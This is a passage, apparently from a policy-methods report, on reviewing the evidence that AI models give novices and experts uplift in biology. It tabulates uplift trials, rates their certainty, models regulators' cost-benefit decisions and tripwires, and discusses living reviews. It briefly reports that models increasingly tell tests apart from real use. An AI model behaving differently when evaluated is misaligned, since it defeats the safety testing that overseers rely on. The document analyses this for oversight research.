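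*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where ten employees attempted a standard procedure. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The gap also shrinks under other definitions of success. It was four to three after two attempts, and three to two when the researchers counted only people whose final product was confirmed by a chemical test. Experts helped participants who were stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

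Developers have also tested trained scientists. A narrative review from mid-2026 found 11 relevant trials and describes two that Anthropic reported in its system cards. In both, biologists with doctorates did written work on a computer. The second trial found a significant benefit, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

| Trial | Participants | Task | People with AI compared with internet only |
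|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written questions on biological threats | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10; not significant |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Non-experts | Writing a virology protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025 | 10 people with no laboratory experience | A standard laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at the first attempt |
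| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | Biologists with doctorates | Written virology task | 1.97 times the score |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 33 biologists with doctorates | Written plans for a catastrophic scenario | 0.64 of the available marks against 0.37 |

Reviewers should check the two Anthropic figures against the system cards before relying on them, because summaries introduce errors. The same narrative review presents 1.42 as the improvement found in the laboratory trial, but that figure is the model's prediction for a hypothetical task. The review also says that no group completed all the core tasks, although nine people did.

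The later trials look more positive than the earlier ones, as one would expect if better models help more, but the table can't establish a trend because the tasks changed along with the models. The developers' trials also tend to be small. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic still considered its own novice trials when it put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025.

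### Why the pooled result misleads

A reviewer in a hurry could pool the two main results in a random-effects meta-analysis, using the logarithms of the ratios and calculating each standard error from the width of the published interval.

| | Ratio (95% interval) | Log ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 1.43 | 0.24 |
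| Pooled | 2.5 (0.9 to 7.1) | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The pooled figure is higher than the best estimate for laboratory work and lower than the one for computer-based tasks. Despite the I² of 86%, a regulator could misread it as showing that AI makes novices about two and a half times as good at biology in general.

The inputs measure different things. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, although Zhang and colleagues call it a difference in accuracy. A 5% chance of being right corresponds to odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an 18% chance, which is close to the accuracy they report. Multiplying the accuracy itself by 4.16 would give 21%. The ratio of the two accuracies is nearer 3.5. The 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, estimated with a statistical model rather than calculated from raw counts.

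Replacing the 1.42 with 0.79, the ratio Hong and colleagues observed, lowers the pooled figure to about 2.0 and widens its interval to 0.4–10. The protocol should therefore specify which ratio to use.

The disagreement between the two studies is more useful than an average of their results. Both gave novices access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference between model generations can't explain much of the gap. The most obvious explanation is the kind of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in their participants, time limits and scoring. A firmer test would have the same people plan a piece of work on a computer and then carry it out.

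### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

If AI helps less in the laboratory, the usual explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people mostly learn by practice and find hard to put into words. An attacker without these skills might fail even with perfect written instructions. On this view, a regulator need not worry much about high scores on written tests.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier create a false sense of security. They use the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, along with past efforts to write down the steps of virology work, to identify the elements of technical success that a language model could put into words. They then question three models from 2024 and find that all three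 give accurate guidance on a difficult virology procedure.

This is good evidence that the models had more knowledge than a reassuring assessment would suggest, but weaker evidence that a novice could use it. We learn little from one successful bomb-maker about how many people tried and failed. A novice might also fail with a conversation that an expert finds accurate, because the novice can't tell which parts matter.

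Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that people can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the more basic skills. To show that many people acquire those skills, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual biological engineering competition. However, most of those students had teachers, so these numbers do not show how quickly someone could learn alone.

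The laboratory trial addresses that question more directly, and its results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to culture cells without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that seeing a technique helps in ways that reading about it does not.

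The main question is whether participants failed because of poor laboratory technique or poor planning. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right materials from a stock list before starting the physical work. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so poor technique looked like the main obstacle.

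However, many of those 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. When the researchers read the laboratory notebooks, they found that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had chosen the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41%, about twice the 21% that the original data implied. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a faulty plan. Some of them would no doubt have failed even with a sound plan.

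Bad advice from the models seems to have caused many of these errors. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect new trials could show more uplift.

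The recoded figures cover only the AI group, so they cannot show whether AI led to more planning errors than the internet did. In the original data, 14 of the 76 people without AI completed the cloning task, slightly more than the 12 of 77 with it. SecureBio staff helped with the laboratory trial, co-wrote the computer-based study, and published both the reanalysis and the article on tacit knowledge, so reviewers should not treat these four sources as independent.

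Brent and McKelvey's warning holds up better in this comparison than their stronger claim that models can already guide motivated users to a biological weapon. That claim goes well beyond the laboratory evidence. Novices in the trial had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned, and they still did no better at the core tasks. But a regulator should not take comfort from the trial simply because the participants were clumsy, since better models can correct a bad plan.

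### Certainty for each kind of task

Using GRADE with the changes suited to AI evidence, reviewers could rate the findings as follows.

| Claim | Successes per 100, internet only and with AI | Certainty | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps novices with difficult computer-based biology tasks | About 5 and 17 | Moderate | One level off for risk of bias |
| Mid-2025 models help novices complete laboratory work | 6.6 and 5.2 (difference from 10 fewer to 7 more) | Low | Two levels off for imprecision |
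| Current models help novices complete laboratory work | No direct estimate | Very low | A further level off for indirectness, because the models have changed |
| AI helps experts complete laboratory work | No estimate | Not rated | No trial found |

For computer-based tasks, the effect is probably too large for moderate bias to have produced it, and the British institute's experiment on protocol writing found an effect in the same direction. The null results from RAND and OpenAI involved older models, so they are not a strong reason to lower the rating for inconsistency. A reviewer using the same evidence to rate the claim "AI helps novices prepare a biological attack" should lower the rating by at least one more level for indirectness.

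For the core laboratory tasks, the best single estimate of AI's effect is slightly negative, the modelled estimate is slightly positive, and the intervals around both include a doubling. The pilot at Los Alamos is too small to show whether AI helps. Reviewers who chose cell culture as their outcome could report that AI may help, but they would have to explain why they chose the task with the most favourable result.

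The last row may matter most to a regulator, because experienced scientists are the people who could go furthest with a little help. The mid-2026 narrative review found no trial that measured whether AI helps them in a laboratory. The written trials with biologists are only indirect evidence, and the developer ran them on its own models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that specialists will gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts from neighbouring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Researchers could test both predictions by repeating the laboratory trial with trained scientists and current models. They would need harder tasks, since trained scientists could probably complete most of the original ones without AI, and recruiting enough of them for eight weeks would be expensive.

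## How strong the evidence must be before a regulator acts

The claim that current AI models help novices complete laboratory work rests on evidence of very low certainty. A regulator who accepts that rating could still order a new trial, require stronger safeguards until the trial's results are available, or leave developers alone.

A certainty rating such as GRADE's describes how much reviewers know. Whether to regulate also depends on how bad the harm would be, how much of it a rule would prevent, and what burdens the rule would impose. People merge these two judgments when they say there is "not enough evidence" without saying what action the evidence would have to justify. Agencies that classify carcinogens keep the judgments separate by rating the hazard before anyone decides what to restrict. If reviewers of AI evidence instead adjust their ratings to support the rule they want, the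 regulator can't tell whether a low rating reflects weak evidence or the reviewers' policy preferences.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Thresholds for computing power illustrate the danger of acting too early. Some governments impose extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power each time a model answers, which these thresholds do not count. Waiting is dangerous partly because major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve significantly from month to month.

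Waiting also helps less than it would in medicine. A drug stays the same while researchers study it, so each trial adds to what regulators know about it. But AI developers had released newer models before the laboratory trial of novices was published. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so some evidence may become harder to collect. A regulator who insists on high certainty about current models may never get it.

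### A simple decision rule

One rule is to act when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability of the harm if nobody acts, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits of AI people would give up. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) applies essentially the same test to expensive safeguards.

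In this example, reviewers have low-certainty evidence that a class of models could help someone cause a loss of $10 billion, the lower of two figures Karnofsky uses to pick out catastrophic threats. The other numbers in the example are invented. The reviewers' best guess is a 2% chance in the coming year, but anything from 0.5% to 10% is plausible.

| Measure | Cost per year | Share of loss prevented | Expected saving at 2% | Break-even probability |
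|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test models without safeguards and report the results | $2 million | 5% | $10 million | 0.4% |
| Stronger safeguards and security | $100 million | 40% | $80 million | 2.5% |
| Ban on release | $2 billion | 80% | $160 million | 25% |

The break-even probability, C / (L × r), is the probability at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost. The testing duty is worth its cost at every probability in the plausible range, and the ban is not worth its cost at any of them, so the regulator can decide on both without another study. The regulator needs more certainty only for the decision on safeguards, which depends on where in the range the true probability lies.

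The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the loss is $100 billion, Karnofsky's higher figure, every break-even probability falls to a tenth of its previous value. The safeguards are then worth their cost throughout the range, and the ban breaks even at a probability of only 2.5%.

Regulators should also compare each measure with the next cheapest one, not only with doing nothing. A ban would prevent $4 billion more of a $10 billion loss than the safeguards would, but it would cost $1.9 billion more. The probability would have to reach 47.5% for the ban to be worth the extra cost.

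### What the rule leaves out

Under the rule, a dollar lost to an attack counts the same as a dollar lost to a ban. But a regulator can lift a ban later and cannot undo a pandemic or recall a model that people have downloaded, which favours acting early when the action is easy to reverse. In a worked example in *CENTRY*, the operator of an AI system that may be drawing on bad data does nothing while the probability of trouble is low. At higher probabilities, the operator disconnects the suspect source. Above 90%, the operator also requires two approved sources to agree before the system gives a confident answer. The operator acts before anyone knows whether the system's answer was wrong, partly because the change is reversible.

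*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, and revise their controls as they learn more. Laws are harder to reverse than software settings, so in practice someone has to be required to revise them. Putting an expiry date on the rule is one way to ensure this.

The rule also compares average losses, so it treats a 2% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $200 million. Many people would pay more than $200 million to avoid that risk.

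The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think it meaningless to estimate the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They also argue against the precautionary principle, which a recital in the EU's code of practice recognises. Their objection to estimates has some merit, since an invented 2% can easily be mistaken for a measurement. But a regulator who declines to estimate still has to decide, and under this rule rejecting the testing duty makes sense only if the probability is below 0.4%. People who cannot agree on the probability may still agree on whether it is above or below that threshold.

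Finally, the rule leaves out the value of waiting for another study. The safeguards narrowly fail the rule's test at a probability of 2%, but that figure might be an average of two possibilities: a one-in-five chance that the true probability is 8% and a four-in-five chance that it is 0.5%. If a study could show which is right, the regulator would require safeguards only in the 8% case, where they save $320 million and cost $100 million, a net gain of $220 million. Because that case has a one-in-five chance, the study is worth up to $44 million for each year that its answer stays valid. A real study would be worth less, because it might be wrong and new models would soon make it out of date. The testing duty could supply some of the same information, so its value is probably higher than the table shows.

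Waiting for the study is a mistake when a measure's expected benefits already exceed its costs. At a best guess of 4%, the safeguards would save an expected $60 million a year after costs, so the regulator would do better to require them and commission the study at the same time.

### The case for a high bar

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" grew more common in 2024 during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Newsom vetoed that September. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They warned that passing major legislation without clearly understanding the risks could do more harm than good. They also asked for research on how much risk AI adds beyond existing technology such as search engines.

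This demand is more limited than its critics sometimes suggest. The high bar applies to highly committal policy, and the decision rule supports that bar for something like the ban in the example. The priorities that Stanford RegLab published from the same statement include more transparency about how developers design and build AI.

Problems arise when people require the same strength of evidence for every rule, or require evidence that no feasible study could provide. For example, a regulator who had promised to act only on a statistically significant result from the laboratory trial would probably have done nothing even if AI had doubled novices' odds of success. Nobody should want direct proof of the worst harms. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out in 2024 that ideally we will never have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none will have happened.

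### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that a high bar for evidence leads regulators to neglect risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent. For example, it is simple to check whether a chatbot repeats a slur, but hard to trace subtle bias in the words it associates with different groups. Harms without precedent are even harder to measure. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and engineers discounted safety warnings partly because of that record.

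Casper and colleagues also argue that industries facing regulation have used calls for more evidence to delay it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, describes this history in more detail. By 1954, an American Cancer Society study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, yet the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they supported organisations that would call for more studies. The first American regulation, a one-line warning on cigarette packs, came in 1966. In the energy industry, ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

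The comparison with tobacco and oil companies fits AI only in part. Those companies had strong evidence and hid it, so a regulator who had seen their files could have acted even if strong evidence were required. Their history is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, but a weaker one for acting on weak evidence. For some AI dangers, the developers may not have strong evidence either. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

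Companies don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least in public. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone. Their data don't cover private lobbying, research funding or test results that companies withhold.

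Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 statement did not list company affiliations held by five of the 17 researchers behind it. Readers should know this, but it doesn't make the statement's argument wrong.

### Rules that produce evidence

In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

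They propose 15 such goals, including national AI institutes, registration of frontier models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had met nine in full and five in part, and that the UK had met only one, by setting up its institute. They doubt that companies will volunteer the information, because lawyers commonly advise against writing down dangers in case an opponent later uses the record in court. Companies that follow this advice leave less evidence for a reviewer to find.

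Developers may object that 15 duties are a heavy burden together. Casper and colleagues answer that process rules generally cost much less than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to carry out some of the most burdensome of these duties. That is reasonable, but process rules still have to be worth their cost. If the testing duty in the example cost $50 million instead of $2 million, its break-even probability would rise from 0.4% to 10%, the top of the plausible range. Registration would probably be well worth its cost, but a full outside assessment of every model might not be.

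Another worry is that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy ought to work.

Bommasani and colleagues reach much the same view in the California Report. They would centre decisions on marginal risk, but they count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. For example, one can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing it explode. Where the evidence is inconclusive, they favour rules that generate more of it, such as public disclosure, legal protection for outside testers, and a system for reporting harmful events. Five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement also worked on this report, so the two camps disagree less than their dispute over the phrase suggests.

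The report also argues for acting quickly. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5% to 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. Policymakers dealt with the incident but not the underlying weaknesses, which became much harder to fix as the network grew. On climate change, the British government's Stern Review put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1% of global GDP a year and the cost of inaction at 5% to 20%. On those figures, cutting emissions would have paid for itself even if it had prevented only a fifth of the lowest estimated loss.

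However, the early warnings proved right in all of these cases. The report's main cases include no false alarms and no early rules that did lasting damage, so they can't show how often early action is worthwhile. They support cheap, reversible rules better than expensive ones.

### Tripwires agreed in advance

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes deciding part of the response before the evidence arrives. A company or regulator names a dangerous capability, called a tripwire, and the safeguards that any model with that capability must have. If the safeguards are not ready, the model is delayed until they are. In his main example, a model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, about $50,000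 and six months, but no deep expertise.

People who expect this capability soon and people who expect it never can both accept the commitment, since the second group expects it to require little more than testing. Karnofsky reserves tripwires for expensive safeguards and thinks inexpensive safeguards can start as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible.

Even with a tripwire, people can disagree about whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed it. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a crossing completely. He suggests designing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well on such a test, regulators should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability, even though it might fail in the real world.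 Regulators can also act before a model reaches the tripwire. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes using lesser capabilities as earlier warning points.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for one company to keep a commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* adds that the company had become less sure how to tell when a model crosses a threshold. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company now relies on arguments that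 it finds reasonable itself. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), does provide for risk reports and external review.

Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that voluntary commitments would not hold back companies racing for large commercial opportunities. Transformer proposes that governments require companies to adopt and keep such commitments, but leave specific thresholds out of the law until people know more.

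In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI prefers to measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, and come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce the thresholds. On the same day, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments and independent testing.

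### When the review becomes the delay

A legislature that requires a systematic review before an agency may act gives opponents of regulation another way to delay it. They can dispute the question, demand a wider search, submit studies at the last minute and sue over excluded studies. Even without obstruction, a full review is slow. Rules that produce evidence can also delay action, because an agency can collect reports for years without having to act on them.

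Lawmakers can limit the delay by setting a deadline and stating in advance which measures would follow from which findings. They can also separate cheap measures from expensive ones. In the earlier example, the testing duty would apply from the start, and the review would determine only whether to add safeguards. A deadline may force reviewers to finish with weak evidence, but they can still report its certainty honestly, and the regulator can compare the plausible range with the break-even probability.

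The law must also specify what happens if the review is late or inconclusive. If the default is to do nothing, a developer that expects an unwelcome finding gains by withholding data. Keeping temporary safeguards in place until the review is finished gives the developer a reason to cooperate, although campaigners who like the safeguards may try to prolong the review. Keeping the safeguards is usually the better default because developers hold most of the missing data, provided that the safeguards lapse if the reviewers miss the deadline after receiving everything they asked for from the developer.

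## Keeping a review current as models change

Even if a regulator meets every deadline, its review may cover models that few people still use. In *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (2017), 195 medical reviews from a public register of protocols took an average of 67.3 weeks to finish and publish. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* (Bugajska, Hild and colleagues, 2025) reports similar times for reviews of animal experiments, with a median of 11.5 months to submission and 16.2 months to publication. The reviewers had expected to finish in 6.8 months, and only about half of the registered protocols led to a publication.

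Models change much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gives METR's estimate that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. A review of 67.3 weeks lasts about 15.5 months, or 4.3 doublings, so the tasks would become about 20 times as long before the review is available to read. During an 11.5-month review, they would still become about nine times as long.

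A twentyfold increase in the length of tasks models can complete does not make the models twenty times as dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls them much "cleaner" than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses companies' internal data to argue that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing far more slowly. Still, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

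### A biorisk review that aged

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked whether public evidence supported the worries that chatbots help people gather information and plan a biological attack, and that specialised AI tools help people design dangerous agents. They describe their work as a review of the available literature but name no databases, search dates or inclusion rules, so nobody can rerun their search to update the review.

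The table on chatbots lists four studies. In one, students used chatbots, but there was no internet-only group for comparison. The RAND and OpenAI experiments found no significant effect. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give the number of participants. According to the caption, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

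Peppin and colleagues, some of whom worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but wrote that dismissing the danger would be irresponsible and asked for the risk to be reassessed continually as new models appeared.

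That reassessment was soon necessary. The newest model in the four studies, Claude 3, was nine months old when the paper came out in December 2024. Peppin and colleagues published a version in conference proceedings in 2025. That same year, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a large effect on protocol writing. In 2026, the two novice trials found a large benefit for work at a computer and little or none in a laboratory.

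The paper's conclusion about information and planning therefore no longer holds for newer models, at least on written and computer-based tasks. It may have been right about the models of 2024, though a few null results were weak evidence for "not meaningfully". The paper's point that laboratory work remains a serious obstacle has held up better.

The wording made the problem worse, because readers in 2026 will take "current" models to mean the ones they use. The paper could instead have concluded that no experiment on models released by March 2024 had clearly shown a benefit over the internet. That sentence would still be accurate, and a regulator could see at once how old the evidence was.

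### Rapid reviews

*Timely Efficient and living systematic reviews* (Snilsveit, 2018) describes decision makers in international development turning to rapid reviews because systematic reviews were slow. Reviewers can save time by doing less at any stage, but some shortcuts do more damage than others when the subject is AI.

| Stage | What reviewers typically cut | What it may cost in a review of AI evidence |
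|---|---|---|
| Question | All but one kind of actor and one outcome | Little, if the regulator agrees to the narrower question |
| Search | Most databases, older studies, requests to experts | Reports that only people in the field know about |
| Screening | The second person, who checks only a sample | Relevant studies that one tired person rejected |
| Extraction | Everything except the main results | Model versions, tools and test dates |
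| Appraisal | Studies that seem unlikely to affect the answer | Weak elicitation behind a reassuring result |
| Synthesis | Meta-analysis | Little, since the results are often too different to pool |

Reviewers of dangerous capabilities should narrow the question rather than skip appraising the evidence. A regulator can commission a second review to cover another actor, but can't tell which scores to believe if no one has appraised them.

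In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) cut much more. To find out what measures people had proposed to reduce AI risk, they picked 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, partly by looking up prominent authors and organisations, and screened them informally. They extracted 831 measures by hand and sorted 815 into 23 groups. This was a sensible way to build a shared vocabulary, and it showed that people use terms such as "red teaming" for quite different activities.

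The counts are much less informative because two documents, one from the American standards agency NIST and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45%. A group may therefore look large because one agency split its advice into many small items. The scan was also not fully current, despite the quick method. It came out in December 2025 but used the third draft of the EU's code of practice, whose final version had appeared that July.

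Reviewers can sometimes work fast without cutting steps. Clark, Glasziou and colleagues (2020), in *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools*, did in two weeks what they say usually takes about a year. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI models can complete grows by only about 9% in that time. But theirs was a medical review, and two weeks may not be long enough to obtain a missing test date from an AI company.

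### Evidence maps

An evidence map shows what researchers have studied but not what they found. Reviewers search broadly, sort the studies by a few features such as actor, task and model, and show how many studies fall into each combination. A map of the biology experiments would show many written tests and none with trained scientists in a laboratory.

Evidence maps are faster to produce than full reviews, but still slow. In *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews*, Pan, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked at reviews of social programmes and found that maps took a median of 13 months from protocol to publication. For systematic reviews, the paper gives 21 months in one place and 2.4 years in another.

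With language models, reviewers can reduce this to weeks or days. Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas (2026), in *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues*, describe a process for deciding what a later review should cover:

1. Researchers and officials agree on broad boundaries for the topic.
2. An information specialist runs a wide search in a small number of sources.
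3. A researcher screens a benchmark set of more than 100 records by hand, and a language model screens the same records.
4. If the model rejects few relevant records, it screens the rest and sorts them into categories.
5. The researchers and officials look at the map together, narrow the question and start on a protocol.

Hollands and colleagues used such maps with England's health department. For a project on vaping, they found about 14,000 records in one database, including more than 1,200 on health effects. Discussing borderline cases led the officials to add nicotine pouches and exclude test-tube studies. For a project on AI in primary care, the map showed at least ten times as much research on clinical uses as on administrative ones. The officials had asked about administrative uses and, after seeing the map, chose to keep that focus. Hollands and colleagues say their account is based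 on their own reflections after the event, and that nobody has formally evaluated the approach.

They also say such a map can guide an early discussion, but a regulator should not publish it as authoritative or use it to find gaps for new research unless someone has established its accuracy. They warn that a good average score may hide poor performance on grey literature with limited abstracts. System cards often have no abstract, so a cell might be empty only because the model had too little text to recognise the right documents.

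### Living reviews

To keep a review current, reviewers first complete an ordinary one. They then repeat the search on a schedule, appraise any new evidence, redo the synthesis and certainty ratings, and publish a dated version with a list of changes.

*The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026) is itself a living review, with monthly searches. Its protocol lists four reasons to consider stopping: the evidence has become conclusive, the topic no longer matters for decisions, no eligible study has appeared in 12 months, or the money has run out. The first version covers studies up to 2 April 2025 but came out in 2026, which shows that readers gain little from monthly searches if publication takes much longer. The *International AI Safety Report* shortens the wait by publishing interim updates between editions.

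The third reason for stopping suits medicine better than AI. After a year without new trials, an answer about an old drug is probably still good, but an answer about AI assistance has become less reliable. Reviewers can still stop searching for AI evidence, but they should mark the conclusion as out of date.

Frequent updates also raise the chance of a false positive. Suppose AI makes no difference to some task, and reviewers recalculate a pooled result after each of ten equal batches of data, using the usual 0.05 threshold. The chance that at least one update looks significant is about 19%. Reviewers who plan to update often should set a stricter threshold in the protocol, or report the estimate and interval without declaring significance at each update.

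### Triggers and expiry dates

A fixed schedule alone is a poor guide to when a review needs updating, because one model release can change the evidence more than six months without one. How long a conclusion lasts depends on its type. A finding that a particular model can do a task remains true unless someone finds a fault in the test. The conclusion that no model can do the task is overturned as soon as one model succeeds in a sound test. An estimate of how much AI helps people becomes outdated as models improve and people get better at using them.

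The last two types need an expiry date. If capability doubles every d months and a regulator will tolerate growth by a factor of k before asking for new evidence, the conclusion lasts d × log₂(k) months. If d is 3.6 and k is 4, that is about seven months. This period should start at the release of the newest model tested, because the evidence doesn't cover later models. Under this rule, Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about chatbots would have expired in October 2024, before they published it. With a doubling time of eight months, the upper end of the British institute's estimate for hacking tasks, it would have lasted until July 2025. Choosing k requires judgment, and task length is a rough stand-in for biological skill, but even a rough date would have warned readers that the conclusion might be out of date.

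Reviewers could combine expiry dates with triggers like these, written into the protocol.

| Event | What reviewers do | The conclusion meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A model sets a new record on a measure named in the protocol | Read its system card and any outside tests within two weeks | Stands, with a note that it does not cover the new model |
| Testers demonstrate a capability that the review said models lacked | Check the scoring and ask for a repeat | Suspended at once |
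| A new trial contradicts the review | Appraise the trial, then redo the synthesis and rating | Suspended if the trial is sound and large enough to change the rating |
| Better tools sharply raise an older model's score | Reappraise every negative result that relied on the weaker tools | Those negative findings are suspended |
| A model's weights become public | Look again at results obtained with safeguards on | No longer covers that model |
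| Researchers retract or correct an included study | Repeat the analysis without it | Suspended if the answer changes |
| The expiry date passes | Repeat the search | Lapses |

The first trigger refers to a record because developers release models too often for reviewers to stop for each one. For the same reason, a weak contradictory study should lead only to a quick appraisal. Otherwise, anyone who disliked a conclusion could get it suspended by posting a bad experiment.

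Reviewers should withdraw a conclusion if the check confirms the problem. Withdrawing "AI does not help novices" returns the question to "unknown" and does not establish that AI helps novices.

### Screening with language models

Monthly updates bring new titles and abstracts to screen, which language models can do cheaply. The most important measure of their screening is sensitivity, also called recall, which is the share of relevant studies that the model keeps. Sensitivity matters most because missing a relevant study can change the review's answer, whereas a reviewer can discard an irrelevant one in a few minutes.

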